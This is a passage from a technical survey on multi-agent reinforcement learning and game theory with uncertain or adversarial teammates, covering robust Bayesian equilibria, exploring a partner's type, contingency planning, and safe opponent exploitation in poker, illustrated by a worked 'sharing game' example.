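Li and colleagues define two equilibria. Write $V_\theta(s)$ for the team's expected discounted reward from state $s$ if the types are $\theta$, $\pi$ for the loyal agents' joint policy, and $\hat\pi$ for the adversary's. In an *ex ante* (beforehand) equilibrium, the loyal agents' policy solves

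$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid H)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot\mid H,\theta)}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

In an *ex interim* (meanwhile) equilibrium, it solves

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid H,b)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot\mid H,\theta)}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $b$ contains each agent's current belief about the types. The only change is from the prior $p(\theta)$ to the posterior $p(\theta\mid H)$. In both cases, the agents average over who the adversary might be but assume the worst about what it would do.

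The paper's main comparison is a proof that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst adversary, whatever the true types are. It assumes that there are finitely many types and that each has a positive prior. Under these assumptions, the posterior converges on the true types. The *ex interim* policy is then the best possible policy for those types, so a policy chosen for the average over all types cannot beat it.

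The proposition compares what the policies actually earn, which can differ from what the agents expect to earn. In the sharing game, an agent that stays 90% sure its partner is reliable expects 0.37 per round from full stakes. If the partner is unreliable, that agent loses 2.60 per round, while a well-informed agent expects 0 and gets it. Li and colleagues likewise point out that an *ex ante* policy can have a high expected value just because its prior is favourable.

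The first step of the proof is weak because an agent may fail to identify its partner even when there are finitely many types and each has a positive prior, as the example of the two retaliating types showed. An adversary can also behave exactly like a loyal teammate until it strikes. The proposition, like Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, covers only the long run.

To compute the *ex interim* policy, Li and colleagues modified HBA's equations so that the adversary minimises the same value that the loyal agents maximise. They then trained neural networks to approximate the solution, calling the system EIR-MAPPO. In half of the training episodes all agents were loyal, and in the other half an adversary controlled one agent, chosen uniformly at random. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing the teammates' policies, which a deployed agent would not, so they trained another network to estimate which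 agent, if any, the adversary controlled, using only an agent's own observations. They updated the adversary's network more often than the loyal agents' so that the loyal agents would always train against a nearly worst-case adversary.

The researchers tested the system in three games:

- In a matching game for two agents, one state rewards them for choosing the same action and the other for choosing different ones. If the partner is an adversary, the best defence is to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time whatever the partner does.
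- In a foraging game, four agents on a 12-by-12 grid must work together to collect food.
- In a small StarCraft II battle, four units fight three. With one unit compromised, it is in effect three against three.

In each game, they froze the trained team and trained a new adversary to take over one member and do as much damage as possible. They repeated this for every member and for five training runs. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three games, and did about as well as a version given the adversary's identity. Without an attack, it cooperated about as well as MAPPO, the standard training method it was built on. Averaged over a wider set of disturbances, including teammates that moved at random or had corrupted observations, its reward was higher than that of the comparison methods by 5.8% in the matching game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

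The StarCraft recordings suggest why beliefs mattered. EAR-MAPPO, one of the other methods, prepared for adversaries *ex ante* and had no belief network. In one of its battles, the compromised unit advanced as if to help, and two damaged units retreated to let it take over. This exposed a third, badly damaged unit, which the enemy destroyed at once. EIR-MAPPO's units retreated when weak, shielded each other and concentrated their fire despite the adversary.

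However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of beliefs. The published settings list a network without memory for choosing actions and a recurrent network, which has memory, for estimating beliefs. If EAR-MAPPO had only the first, some of its disadvantage may have come from having no memory of its teammates' earlier actions. The tests also matched the training closely, with at most one adversary, fixed for the whole episode, in teams of two to four.

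Later work has extended the method and qualified its results. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reports that Nika and colleagues extended the framework in 2024 to games in which the agents have different interests and an attacker may control up to a set number of them.

The 2023 paper also reported that EIR-MAPPO withstood corrupted observations it had not seen in training, reasoning that bad observations do harm only by causing bad actions. But a follow-up by the same lead author, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found that robustness to disturbed actions did not carry over to disturbed observations or environments, and gave EIR-MAPPO as an example of a method with this weakness. It also found that robustness to small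 disturbances of every agent did not carry over to a large disturbance of one agent. The study ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance.

They also found that training settings, such as the learning rate, affected results more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. Better settings alone improved robustness by about 35% on average. One method's lead of 6% or even 25% over another could therefore partly reflect how well its settings happened to suit the task.

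### When the belief itself is wrong

The main objection to choosing actions by expected value is that it gives no protection if the belief is wrong. HBA's +1.86 in the sharing game is an average over two types in equal proportions, and the real partner may be of neither type.

A wrong prior does limited harm in this game, because the agent soon corrects it. If a quarter of partners are reliable rather than the expected half, HBA's plan still earns about 0.3 on average. It loses on average only when fewer than about one in five partners is reliable.

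A missing type can do much more harm. Suppose the partner honours every small stake and breaks every full one. HBA makes two small stakes, which the partner honours, then makes a full stake that it values at +0.20 and loses 5. It makes three more small stakes, which the partner also honours, then makes another full stake that it values at +0.25 and loses 5 again. It then stops staking, with a total of −9.5. The cruder most-likely-type rule loses only 4.9 to the same partner because it stops after the first broken stake. So the plan with the higher expected value loses almost twice as much when the belief is wrong in this way, and an agent that never stakes loses nothing.

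A defender of HBA would reply that this partner should have been on the list. If the agent had given that partner a prior of 5% and split the rest evenly, the first full stake would have had an expected payoff of −0.27 in its own round instead of +0.20. This is an advantage of using the whole distribution, since the most-likely-type rule would ignore a 5% possibility.

Another response is to plan for a range of priors instead of one. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compares teams trained for one assumed distribution of types with teams trained to keep their regret small over a range of distributions around it. Regret means how far a team falls short of the best it could have done. Training over a range helps if the listed types are right but their assumed frequencies are somewhat off, though it doesn't add a type that nobody listed.

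Sun and Wang do without a prior altogether. In their model, an unknown but fixed group of teammates can see the team's plan and secretly replace their own parts of it. The learner sees its plans, the rewards and the resulting states, but never who interfered or how. Over $K$ episodes, Sun and Wang measure how far its policies fall short of the safest possible one:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-m_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big).$$

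Here $v^*$ is the team's safety value, $W(\pi_k)$ is what the policy in episode $k$ would earn against the worst possible interference, and $m_k$ is what it is expected to earn against the actual interference. With their learning method, the first sum on the right grows only with the square root of $K$, up to logarithmic factors. The method relies on a planning step for which they give no efficient algorithm. The second sum measures how much less the policies would have earned against the worst possible interference than against the actual interference, and the learner never observes it.

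They prove that this gap can't be closed from the record alone. For example, suppose a team can follow plan A or plan B, and both have always succeeded because a compromised teammate hasn't yet interfered with either. Interference would ruin only plan A in one possible world and only plan B in another. The records are identical in both worlds, so the team can't tell which plan is safe. Whatever learning method it uses, in at least one of these worlds it chooses the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average. This holds even if the team knows which teammate is compromised.

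An adversary that always does as much harm as it can is easier to learn from, because it makes the second sum zero and every attack exposes a weakness. A partner that holds back is more dangerous, because its good record is little evidence of what it could do. Only limits on how much the agent can lose, whatever the agent believes, can protect it against such a partner.

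## Testing a partner and postponing commitment

An agent that isn't yet sure enough of its partner to take a large risk can take a small one to learn more. It can also choose actions that keep several plans open until it has seen enough of the partner's behaviour to choose between them. Both approaches require giving something up, and some partners behave well only until the test is over.

### What a test is worth

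*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) describes the value of information as the expected improvement in future decisions. A short-sighted agent ignores this value. In the sharing game, it considers only the average loss of 0.095 from a small stake, so it never makes one and never learns about its partner.

The small stake is still worth making. HBA opens with one and earns 1.86 on average, so the loss of 0.095 leads to about 1.95 in later payoffs.

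Information is valuable only if it could change a later decision. Here that takes two honoured stakes, because one raises the chance that the partner will honour the next to only 79%, short of the 83% that a full stake requires. So the agent has to plan two tests together. The first loses 0.095 on average and the second 0.019, allowing for the chance that the agent gives up after the first. The partner honours both 53% of the time, and the next full stake is then worth 0.20. If only one round is left for a full stake, the average gain from testing is 0.108, less than the 0.114 that the tests lose. If two rounds are left, the gain is 0.32. An agent that looks three rounds ahead therefore stakes nothing, while one that looks four rounds ahead starts testing.

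### Choosing actions for what they reveal

In the 1990s, researchers built agents that experiment on their partners. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that exploring could significantly improve the results of an agent that learned a model of its opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. But if an agent has only one model and it fits everything so far, the agent has no particular reason to try other actions, even if many other models fit equally well.

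Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, therefore gave the agent a probability distribution over several models of its opponent. The agent looks ahead and scores each action by how much it contributes in the long run to payoffs and to knowledge of the opponent. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan against this mixture of models. They found that this method did better than other ways of exploring in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They returned to the subject in *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999).

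Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents that must also learn the payoffs and how the environment changes. As in HBA, the value of an action includes the effect of its result on the agent's later decisions. Calculating this value exactly is usually infeasible, so they tried two shortcuts.

The one-step method works out how each possible result would change the belief, then values the new belief as if it would never change again. The perfect-information method estimates how much the agent would gain if it learned that the true value of action $a$ was $q$. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the current estimates for the best and second-best actions, the gain is

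$$\begin{cases}Q_2-q & \text{if } a \text{ is currently best and } q<Q_2,\\ q-Q_1 & \text{if } a \text{ is not currently best and } q>Q_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent adds the average gain to each action's expected value and picks the action with the highest total.

Both shortcuts would fail in the sharing game. An agent using the one-step method would never stake anything, because no single result makes a full stake worthwhile. The perfect-information method samples possible payoffs but averages over the partner's strategies, so it assigns no value to learning only about the partner. Since the payoffs in the sharing game are known, an agent using this method wouldn't stake anything either.

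Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested the shortcuts where the payoffs were also uncertain. In their penalty game, two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. Each earns 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, each loses 20. Any other combination earns them 0. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose any action expects −3.3 from the first or third action and 0.67 from the second, so a short-sighted player with this belief chooses the second.

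Three earlier methods pushed players towards a best outcome however much they lost on the way. Players using them reached one in nearly all of 30 runs, but lost so much that players using either shortcut, the perfect-information method or the one-step method, earned significantly more in total, with later payoffs discounted by 5% per round. Players using the perfect-information method reached a best outcome in 25 runs. Those using the one-step method did so in 14 and settled for the safe outcome in the other 16.

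When the penalty was 100, players who started with good information about the payoffs mostly chose the safe outcome, and they still earned much more than players using the other methods. But with a penalty of 20 and a discount of 25% per round, a general-purpose learning method called WoLF-PHC beat the perfect-information shortcut. Both players always used the same method, so the experiments don't show how well either shortcut works with a stranger.

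### Tests that cannot be undone

When a test fails in the sharing game, the agent loses its stake, but the partner's later behaviour doesn't change. Other partners may react to being tested. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One possible partner always cooperates, and another follows the grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for ever. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the partner's cooperation if it is following grim trigger.

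In their version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player 1. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the agent cares only about its own payoff. If it defects throughout, it earns 40 against the partner who always cooperates and 22 against the grim one. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, when the partner can no longer retaliate, it earns 31 against either. Defecting from the start is better only if the agent thinks the partner is more likely to be the unconditional cooperator than the grim one.

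An agent can make this comparison only if grim trigger is on its list of possible partner types. Chakraborty and Stone's learning algorithm explores by assuming that, after any history it hasn't seen before, the opponent will do whatever is best for the agent. This leads the agent to try new actions, which works well if it can always get back to where it was, but a grim trigger partner never cooperates again after a defection. Chakraborty and Stone's remedy applies to agents that meet many partners from the same population, such as an auctioneer with a pool of bidders. The agent loses the first grim trigger partner's cooperation but can use what it learned with the next one.

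That doesn't help an agent that has only one partner or whose partners share their experiences. Albrecht and Stone listed safe and efficient exploration among the field's open problems.

### The partner who honours only small stakes

A small test also reveals little about a partner that treats small and large stakes differently, such as the one in the previous section who honoured every small stake and broke every full one. Suppose the agent now lists this opportunist, with a prior of 10%, and gives the reliable and unreliable types 45% each. After $n$ honoured small stakes in a row, the probability that the partner would honour a full stake is

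$$q_n=\frac{0.45\times0.95^{\,n+1}+0.45\times0.40^{\,n+1}}{0.45\times0.95^{\,n}+0.45\times0.40^{\,n}+0.10}.$$

The opportunist appears only in the denominator, because it passes every small test and fails every full one.

| Honoured small stakes | Probability of the opportunist | Chance of a full stake being honoured | Payoff of a full stake at once | Payoff including later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
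| 0 | 10% | 0.61 | −1.36 | −2.87 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.68 | −0.95 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.72 | −0.70 | +1.67 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.73 | −0.59 | +2.05 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.74 | −0.57 | +1.85 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.73 | −0.59 | +1.41 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.71 | −0.73 | −0.23 |

The last column assumes that the agent stakes the full amount until the end of the game if the partner honours the first stake, and stakes nothing more if it doesn't.

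Small tests alone can never justify a full stake on its own merits, because the chance of it being honoured peaks at about 0.74, below the required 5/6. The first few successful tests raise that chance by nearly ruling out the unreliable type. Further successes slowly lower it, because a reliable partner occasionally breaks a small promise and the opportunist never does, so a long perfect record is evidence for the opportunist.

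However, a full stake is itself a test, and the only one that can expose the opportunist. After four honoured small stakes, six rounds remain and a full stake loses 0.57 on average. If the partner honours it, the opportunist is ruled out and the agent is almost 99% sure of "reliable", which makes each of the other five rounds worth about 0.66. In all, the full stake is worth

$$-0.57+0.738\times5\times0.657\approx+1.85.$$

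The agent can earn slightly more, about 1.95, by returning to small stakes after a broken promise, because even the opportunist keeps its promises when the stakes are small. If the agent kept the stakes small in all six rounds, it would earn about 0.41.

The result depends on how common opportunists are and how many rounds remain. If the agent's prior for that type were above about 21%, it would do better to continue with small stakes. By the ninth round, the full stake is no longer worth making, because only one round would be left to use what the agent learns from it.

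A full stake exposes this partner because the type breaks *every* full stake. Another partner might honour the first full stake and break the second. The agent could add that type to its list, but then it would have to consider one that waits for the third. Each added type makes trust harder to establish, and no finite series of tests rules out a partner that will first break a stake in the round after the last test.

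### Keeping several plans open

Sometimes the agent can learn its partner's type without giving anything up, because the partner's next actions will reveal it. A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road may not know whether the pedestrian will carry on to the right or turn back to the left. It will be obvious a second or two later, but until then the driver needs to move in a way that suits both possibilities.

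Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, turned this into a planning method. The robot makes one plan for each possible intent $\theta$ of the other agent, but the plans must all begin with the same actions. They may separate only at a *branching time* $t_b$, when the robot expects to know the intent. If $b(\theta)$ is the current probability of an intent, $J$ the robot's cost, and $z_\theta^R$ and $z_\theta^H$ the paths of the robot and the person under that intent, the robot solves

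$$\min_{z^R}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J(z_\theta^R,z_\theta^H)\quad\text{with the same controls under every }\theta\text{ before }t_b.$$

Each possible version of the person also chooses the best path for its own intent, given what the robot would do. The method looks for an equilibrium, in which neither the robot nor any version of the person could do better by changing its path slightly. The robot carries out the first step of its path, observes the result, updates its belief and plans again.

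Two familiar approaches put the branching time at one extreme or the other. If the plans branch at the first step, they share nothing and the robot must pick one, usually the plan for the most likely intent. If they branch at the end of the planning period, the robot follows a single plan that must be safe for every intent, as though it would never learn anything. With the pedestrian, this means braking hard because both sides of the road seem blocked. A plan that branches in between can rely on part of the road being clear by the time the car arrives, whichever way the pedestrian goes.

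Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by simulating each intent in turn. They feed the predicted movements into the belief update and note when the robot would become certain enough (about 96% with two intents). The branching time is the latest of these times. It comes sooner if the possible intents lead to clearly different movements.

The researchers simulated the pedestrian scene and a motorway scene in which the car ahead might change lanes. They used 70 starting arrangements for each and five levels of unpredictability in the other agents' movements. Robots that planned for the most likely intent, or assumed that everyone would keep the same velocity, failed significantly more often than the rest. The contingency planner and the robot that expected never to learn the intent each failed in under 1% of runs. The contingency planner had lower costs, but this advantage depended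 on estimating the branching time. A version that always expected certainty at the next step did worse, and one given the true branching time did better. The simulated people followed the same kind of game-theoretic plan that the robot used to predict them, so real people could be harder to anticipate.

A contingency game relies on information arriving whatever the agent does. In the sharing game, an agent planning this way might expect to know its partner's type by the third round and stake nothing until then. But a partner who receives no stake reveals nothing, so the agent would still be uncertain in the third round and would keep waiting. The method is better suited to a car planning around pedestrians, because their movements give it information however it drives.

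### When different agents reveal themselves at different times

The original method uses a single branching time for all agents. If two pedestrians are crossing and the second sets off later, the robot must either assume it will learn both intents when it learns the first, or wait until it knows both before acting on the first.

Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, let the plan branch more than once. If two people each have two possible intents, the robot makes four plans, one for each combination, that all begin with the same actions. The plans split into two pairs when the robot expects to know the first person's intent, and each pair splits again when the robot expects to know the second person's. The second split can come at a different time in each pair, because the robot's reaction to the first person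 changes what it will see of the second.

In 100 simulated crossings with randomised positions and delays, the robot passed both people safely in 94 cases with the new method and 66 with a single branching time. In the 62 cases where both methods succeeded, the new method's objective value (lower is better) was 15% lower and its changes of control were 26% smaller. The average computing time per step fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, partly because the computer worked on the four combinations in parallel. The new time is still more than twice the 0.2 seconds that each simulated step represents.

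Most of the remaining failures happened when the second person followed closely behind the first, which left the robot little time to adapt. Sometimes the robot slowed so much that it had no way through, and sometimes the solver ran out of iterations before finding a safe plan. Each additional person with two possible intents doubles the number of combinations. In a larger demonstration with four uncertain vehicles and 16 combinations, a typical step took 2.14 seconds.

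An agent can also postpone commitment for too long. Two warehouse robots may keep giving way to each other without either reaching its destination, or a cautious car may miss its exit because it never forces its way into the right lane. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) puts a set of long-term rules above the contingency game. The rules forbid some actions and allow others only a limited number of times. If the robot keeps returning to certain situations, they also require it to keep taking one of the actions that make progress. Within those rules, the contingency game determines the robot's movements from moment to moment. The guarantee of progress depends on assumptions about the other agents, for example that another robot will leave a room when asked. The researchers tested the method in simulated driving and on real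 robots.

### How much an agent can observe within a loss limit

Contingency planning and the earlier testing methods use the agent's belief to decide which risks to take, so if that belief is wrong, a test can lead to a much larger loss than expected. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, instead sets a maximum loss the agent will accept against any opponent and works out how much the agent can learn within that limit.

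The setting is poker, where a player who folds doesn't show their cards. Suppose an opponent holds either a strong or a weak hand and may call or fold when the agent bets. The agent sees the opponent's cards only after a call. If it estimates behaviour from the hands it has seen, it will conclude that the opponent never folds with either hand. More generally, the estimate for action $a$ converges to

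$$p(a)\times\frac{P(\text{cards shown}\mid a)}{P(\text{cards shown})},$$

which is the true frequency $p(a)$ only if all the opponent's actions are equally likely to lead to a showdown. More data make the agent more confident in the wrong number. Two opponents can even fold equally often overall, one mostly with weak hands and the other mostly with strong ones, and an agent that only watches won't be able to tell them apart.

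The agent can solve this by playing to a showdown some hands that it would otherwise have ended earlier. It then sees how often the opponent continues with each kind of hand. Since the rules of the game determine how often each kind is dealt, the agent can work out by subtraction how often the opponent folds it.

Such tests may be bad poker, so Guo limits them. The agent starts from a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of $v$ per hand, and may use any strategy $x$ whose worst-case average is at least $v-\rho$. The *safe observation capacity* of an opponent's decision $I$ is

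$$\kappa_\rho(I)=\max_x\,\omega_x(I)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_y U(x,y)\ge v-\rho,$$

where $\omega_x(I)$ measures how often the deal and the agent's own play allow that decision to arise, and $U(x,y)$ is the agent's average payoff against opponent $y$. A larger allowance $\rho$ never reduces the capacity, but each further increase buys the same amount or less. The initial slope is in effect the price of information, because it gives the extra observation that the first bit of allowance buys.

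If the agent can always play on to a showdown from the decision in question, the number of hands it needs is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_\rho(I)\,\pi\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\pi$ is how often the opponent's own play reaches the decision and continues without folding, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error. Guo proves that, under some further conditions, no safe method can do much better.

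Each time the agent makes a stake in the sharing game, it sees what the partner does, so capacity is how often the agent can stake without exceeding its accepted loss. The worst partner breaks every promise, so the agent loses 0.5 on a small stake and 5 on a full one. An agent that accepts a worst-case average loss of 0.1 per round can therefore make a small stake in 20% of rounds or a full stake in 2%. If it accepts no loss, it can never observe anything. Testing for the opportunist takes a full stake, so it uses ten times as much of the accepted loss as an ordinary test.

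Guo tested the method on simplified poker endgames with a million hands each and an allowance of half an ante per hand. One opponent folded too often in the last betting round. Against it, an agent that only watched could guarantee a gain of 0.485 antes per hand over its safe strategy, while one that chose its tests at random could guarantee 0.588. An agent using Guo's method, which focuses tests on decisions where the opponent's public behaviour looks unusual, reached 0.692. Against an opponent with no weakness, this agent found nothing to test and kept to the safe strategy.

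Testing made a larger difference against an opponent whose public behaviour looked normal but who folded and called with the wrong hands. The best safe response was worth 0.815 per hand. An agent without tests could guarantee only −0.065, the value of its safe strategy, however many hands it watched. With tests, it could guarantee 0.684 after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after ten million. Because the opponent's public behaviour gave no clue about where to test, the agent had to spread some tests over a list of decisions chosen in advance. These tests revealed the abnormal play in all 30 simulated runs and raised no false alarms in 30 runs with a normal opponent.

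The limit on losses holds even if the opponent adapts, but what the agent learns is accurate only if the opponent plays the same way throughout. An opponent that noticed the tests could, like the opportunist, behave differently during them. The limit applies to the average payoff of each hand, so losses can add up. In the main experiments, the agent tested its opponent for 800,000 hands. With an allowance of half an ante per hand, the worst possible opponent could have won up to 400,000 antes more than against the safe strategy.

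## Limiting the loss when the belief is wrong

An agent that limits its possible losses also gives up some of what it could earn when its belief is right. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, worked out how much. They compared the agent's payoff with the most it could have earned if it had known how the other player really behaves. Let $\theta$ be the agent's belief, $\theta^*$ the truth, and $\pi(\theta)$ the strategy the agent plays given its belief. If the belief is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shortfall is

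$$\Delta(\varepsilon;\pi)=\max_{d(\theta,\theta^*)\le\varepsilon}\Big(\max_{\phi}u(\phi,\theta^*)-u(\pi(\theta),\theta^*)\Big).$$

The *missed opportunity* is $\Delta(0;\pi)$, the largest shortfall when the belief is correct. The *risk* is the largest shortfall for any belief, however wrong.

### The price of safety

In matching pennies, suppose the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Tossing a fair coin is the safe strategy because it earns 0 on average against any opponent. Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent always plays heads. It plays heads, the best response, with probability $L$ and tosses the coin with probability $1-L$. If the prediction is right, the agent earns $L$ on average, which is $1-L$ less than it could have earned. If the opponent always plays tails instead, the agent loses $L$ on average when it could have won 1, a shortfall of $1+L$.

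No other strategy offers a better trade-off. To miss at most $1-L$ when it correctly predicts "always heads", an agent must play heads with probability at least $(1+L)/2$. Similarly, when it predicts "always tails", it must play heads with probability at most $(1-L)/2$. If that prediction is wrong and the opponent always plays heads, the agent loses at least $L$ on average, a shortfall of at least $1+L$. Missed opportunity and risk therefore add up to at least 2, so an agent can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

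"Risk" in this sense includes forgone gains as well as losses. An agent that always tosses the coin has a risk of 1, though it loses nothing on average. The agent in the example risks only $L$ if risk is measured against the safety value.

For other games, let $\mu$ be the largest expected gain or loss that is possible against any listed type, and $\nu$ the least that a fully informed agent would earn against any of them. Let $\eta$ be the greatest distance between two listed types, found by adding up the differences between their action probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that an agent mixing the two strategies in this way misses at most

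$$(1-L)(\mu-\nu)\quad\text{and has a risk of at most}\quad(1-L)(\mu-\nu)+L\mu\eta.$$

In matching pennies, $\mu=1$, $\nu=0$ and $\eta=2$, which gives $1-L$ and $1+L$ again. They also prove a lower bound on the risk. For some game with the same $\mu$ and $\nu$, any agent that misses no more than $(1-L)(\mu-\nu)$ has a risk of at least $(\kappa\mu-\nu)(1+L)$, where $\kappa$ measures how different the listed types are and is at most 1. The two bounds are equal if the game is fair ($\nu=0$) and the list contains either every possible strategy or just two that differ enough to make $\kappa=1$.

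The second bound describes the least favourable game, and the sharing game is more favourable. Suppose that in a single round the agent makes a full stake with probability $L$ if it believes the partner is reliable, and stakes nothing otherwise. It misses $0.70(1-L)$, and its risk is the larger of $2.60L$ and $0.70$. It can raise $L$ to 27% without increasing its risk, because it already forgoes 0.70 when it refuses to trust a reliable partner. The general bounds for this list of types are much looser, at $2.60(1-L)$ for what the agent misses and $2.60+0.26L$ for its risk. These figures all assume that the partner is one of the two listed types. The agent would lose $5L$ to a partner that breaks every promise.

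Li and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic Bayesian games, where the agent plans with a weighted average of two values for each action, one assuming that its belief is right and the other assuming the worst listed types. The upper and lower bounds again have the same form, but their constants can differ greatly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\nu=0$, the upper bound on the reward missed by an agent that ignores its belief is 411 times the largest one-step reward. This bound is uninformative because the total rewards from any two strategies can differ by at most 20 times the largest one-step reward.

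### Preparing for a model that may be wrong

An agent often responds to a single predicted strategy, such as the average of its posterior. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that the expected payoff against a probability distribution over strategies equals the payoff against their average, so responding to the average loses nothing in a single game. They note that the prediction may still be wrong because the opponent may change its strategy, perhaps to deceive the agent, because the observations may be too few or too noisy, or because the opponent may follow a fixed strategy that the model doesn't allow for.

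Small errors in the predicted probability do little harm. In the sharing game, each percentage point of error changes the expected value of a full stake by 0.06. An agent that expects its partner to honour 95% of stakes can therefore be more than 11 points too high before a full stake makes a loss on average.

For larger errors, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed the *restricted Nash response* in 2007. The agent prepares for an opponent who follows the predicted strategy $m$ with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever is best for itself. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent solves

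$$\max_\sigma\Big[p\,u(\sigma,m)+(1-p)\min_\tau u(\sigma,\tau)\Big].$$

This gives the safe strategy when $p=0$ and the best response to the prediction when $p=1$. Suppose the sharing-game agent predicts a reliable partner but allows for one that breaks every promise. A full stake is then worth $0.70p-5(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 88%, so the agent stakes everything above that value and nothing below it.

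Poker involves many decisions, and different parts of the strategy can change at different values of $p$, so the method finds real compromises. According to Ganzfried and Sun, Johanson and colleagues typically set $p$ to 0.95 or 0.99. The resulting strategies won nearly as much as a full best response but were much less exploitable.

Ganzfried and Sun object that preparing for a perfect counter-strategy is too cautious if the agent is fairly confident in its model. They suggest preparing only for opponents close to the prediction. A similar, earlier method from *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and its expected payoff stays above the minimax payoff with high probability.

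In the sharing game, an agent that is confident of a rate of at least 90% can count on an average gain of at least 0.40 from a full stake. Using this lower bound protects the agent against a slightly wrong estimate, but not against the opportunist, whose record with small stakes would produce the same confidence.

### Risking only past winnings

An agent can also let its results determine how much it risks. In a method that McCracken and Bowling published in 2004, called safe policy selection, the agent has an allowance $r$. It picks the strategy that does best against its prediction, provided that the strategy's worst-case expected payoff is no more than $r$ below the safety value $v$. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, give the rule for updating the allowance before round $n$:

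$$r_n=r_{n-1}+\frac1n+u(\sigma_{n-1},a_{n-1})-v,$$

where $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the agent's last strategy and $a_{n-1}$ the opponent's last action. The allowance grows when the agent does better than the safety value and shrinks when it does worse. It also grows by $1/n$ regardless of results, which adds up to 2.9 over ten rounds and 7.5 over a thousand. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero, but the agent can finish any particular series of rounds below the safety value.

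Ganzfried and Sandholm removed the free additions in 2015. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain their method, which depends on *gifts*. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, because the agent can then expect more than the value of the game without taking any risk. The agent keeps an account $k$, which starts at zero, and may play any strategy that can lose at most $k$ relative to $v$ in expectation. After each round it sets

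$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,\tau_t)-v.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with what the agent has just seen, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever it did not see. It also credits itself with the expected payoff of its strategy rather than its actual winnings, which may be due to luck.

The agent never risks more than the account contains, so the balance can't fall below zero. The expected balance also never exceeds the agent's expected winnings above $v$. Over any number of rounds, the agent's expected total is therefore at least what it would get by always playing safe.

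But some games have no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 against every opponent, even one that always plays rock, so the account never grows and the agent can never start exploiting anyone. The sharing game has the same problem, because an agent that stakes nothing earns nothing from even the best partner. The agent therefore needs an initial allowance (the next section describes a version for social dilemmas).

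Suppose the sharing-game agent has an initial allowance of 5. It could place two small stakes and then full ones, stopping for good at the first broken promise. Its worst possible total is −4.8, which occurs if the partner honours both small stakes and then breaks its promise on the first full one. With an allowance of 0.5, the agent could place only small stakes until the first broken promise.

| Plan | Even prior | Partner that breaks every full stake |
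|---|---|---|
| Never stake | 0 | 0 |
| Small stakes until the first broken promise | +0.06 | +1.0 |
| Two small stakes, then full ones, until the first broken promise | +1.67 | −4.8 |
| HBA, planning to the end | +1.86 | −9.5 |

Total over ten rounds; the even-prior figures are averages.

Limiting the loss to 5 lowers the agent's average payoff by only about 0.2 if its beliefs are right, and it halves the loss to the opportunist. With a limit of 0.5, the agent gives up nearly everything it could have earned.

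Nobody can compute exact equilibria for large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Players solve a simplified version and translate the result back to the full game, so the agent can't guarantee $v$. Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of whatever fixed strategy the agent starts from, and guarantee only that the agent will do no worse than that.

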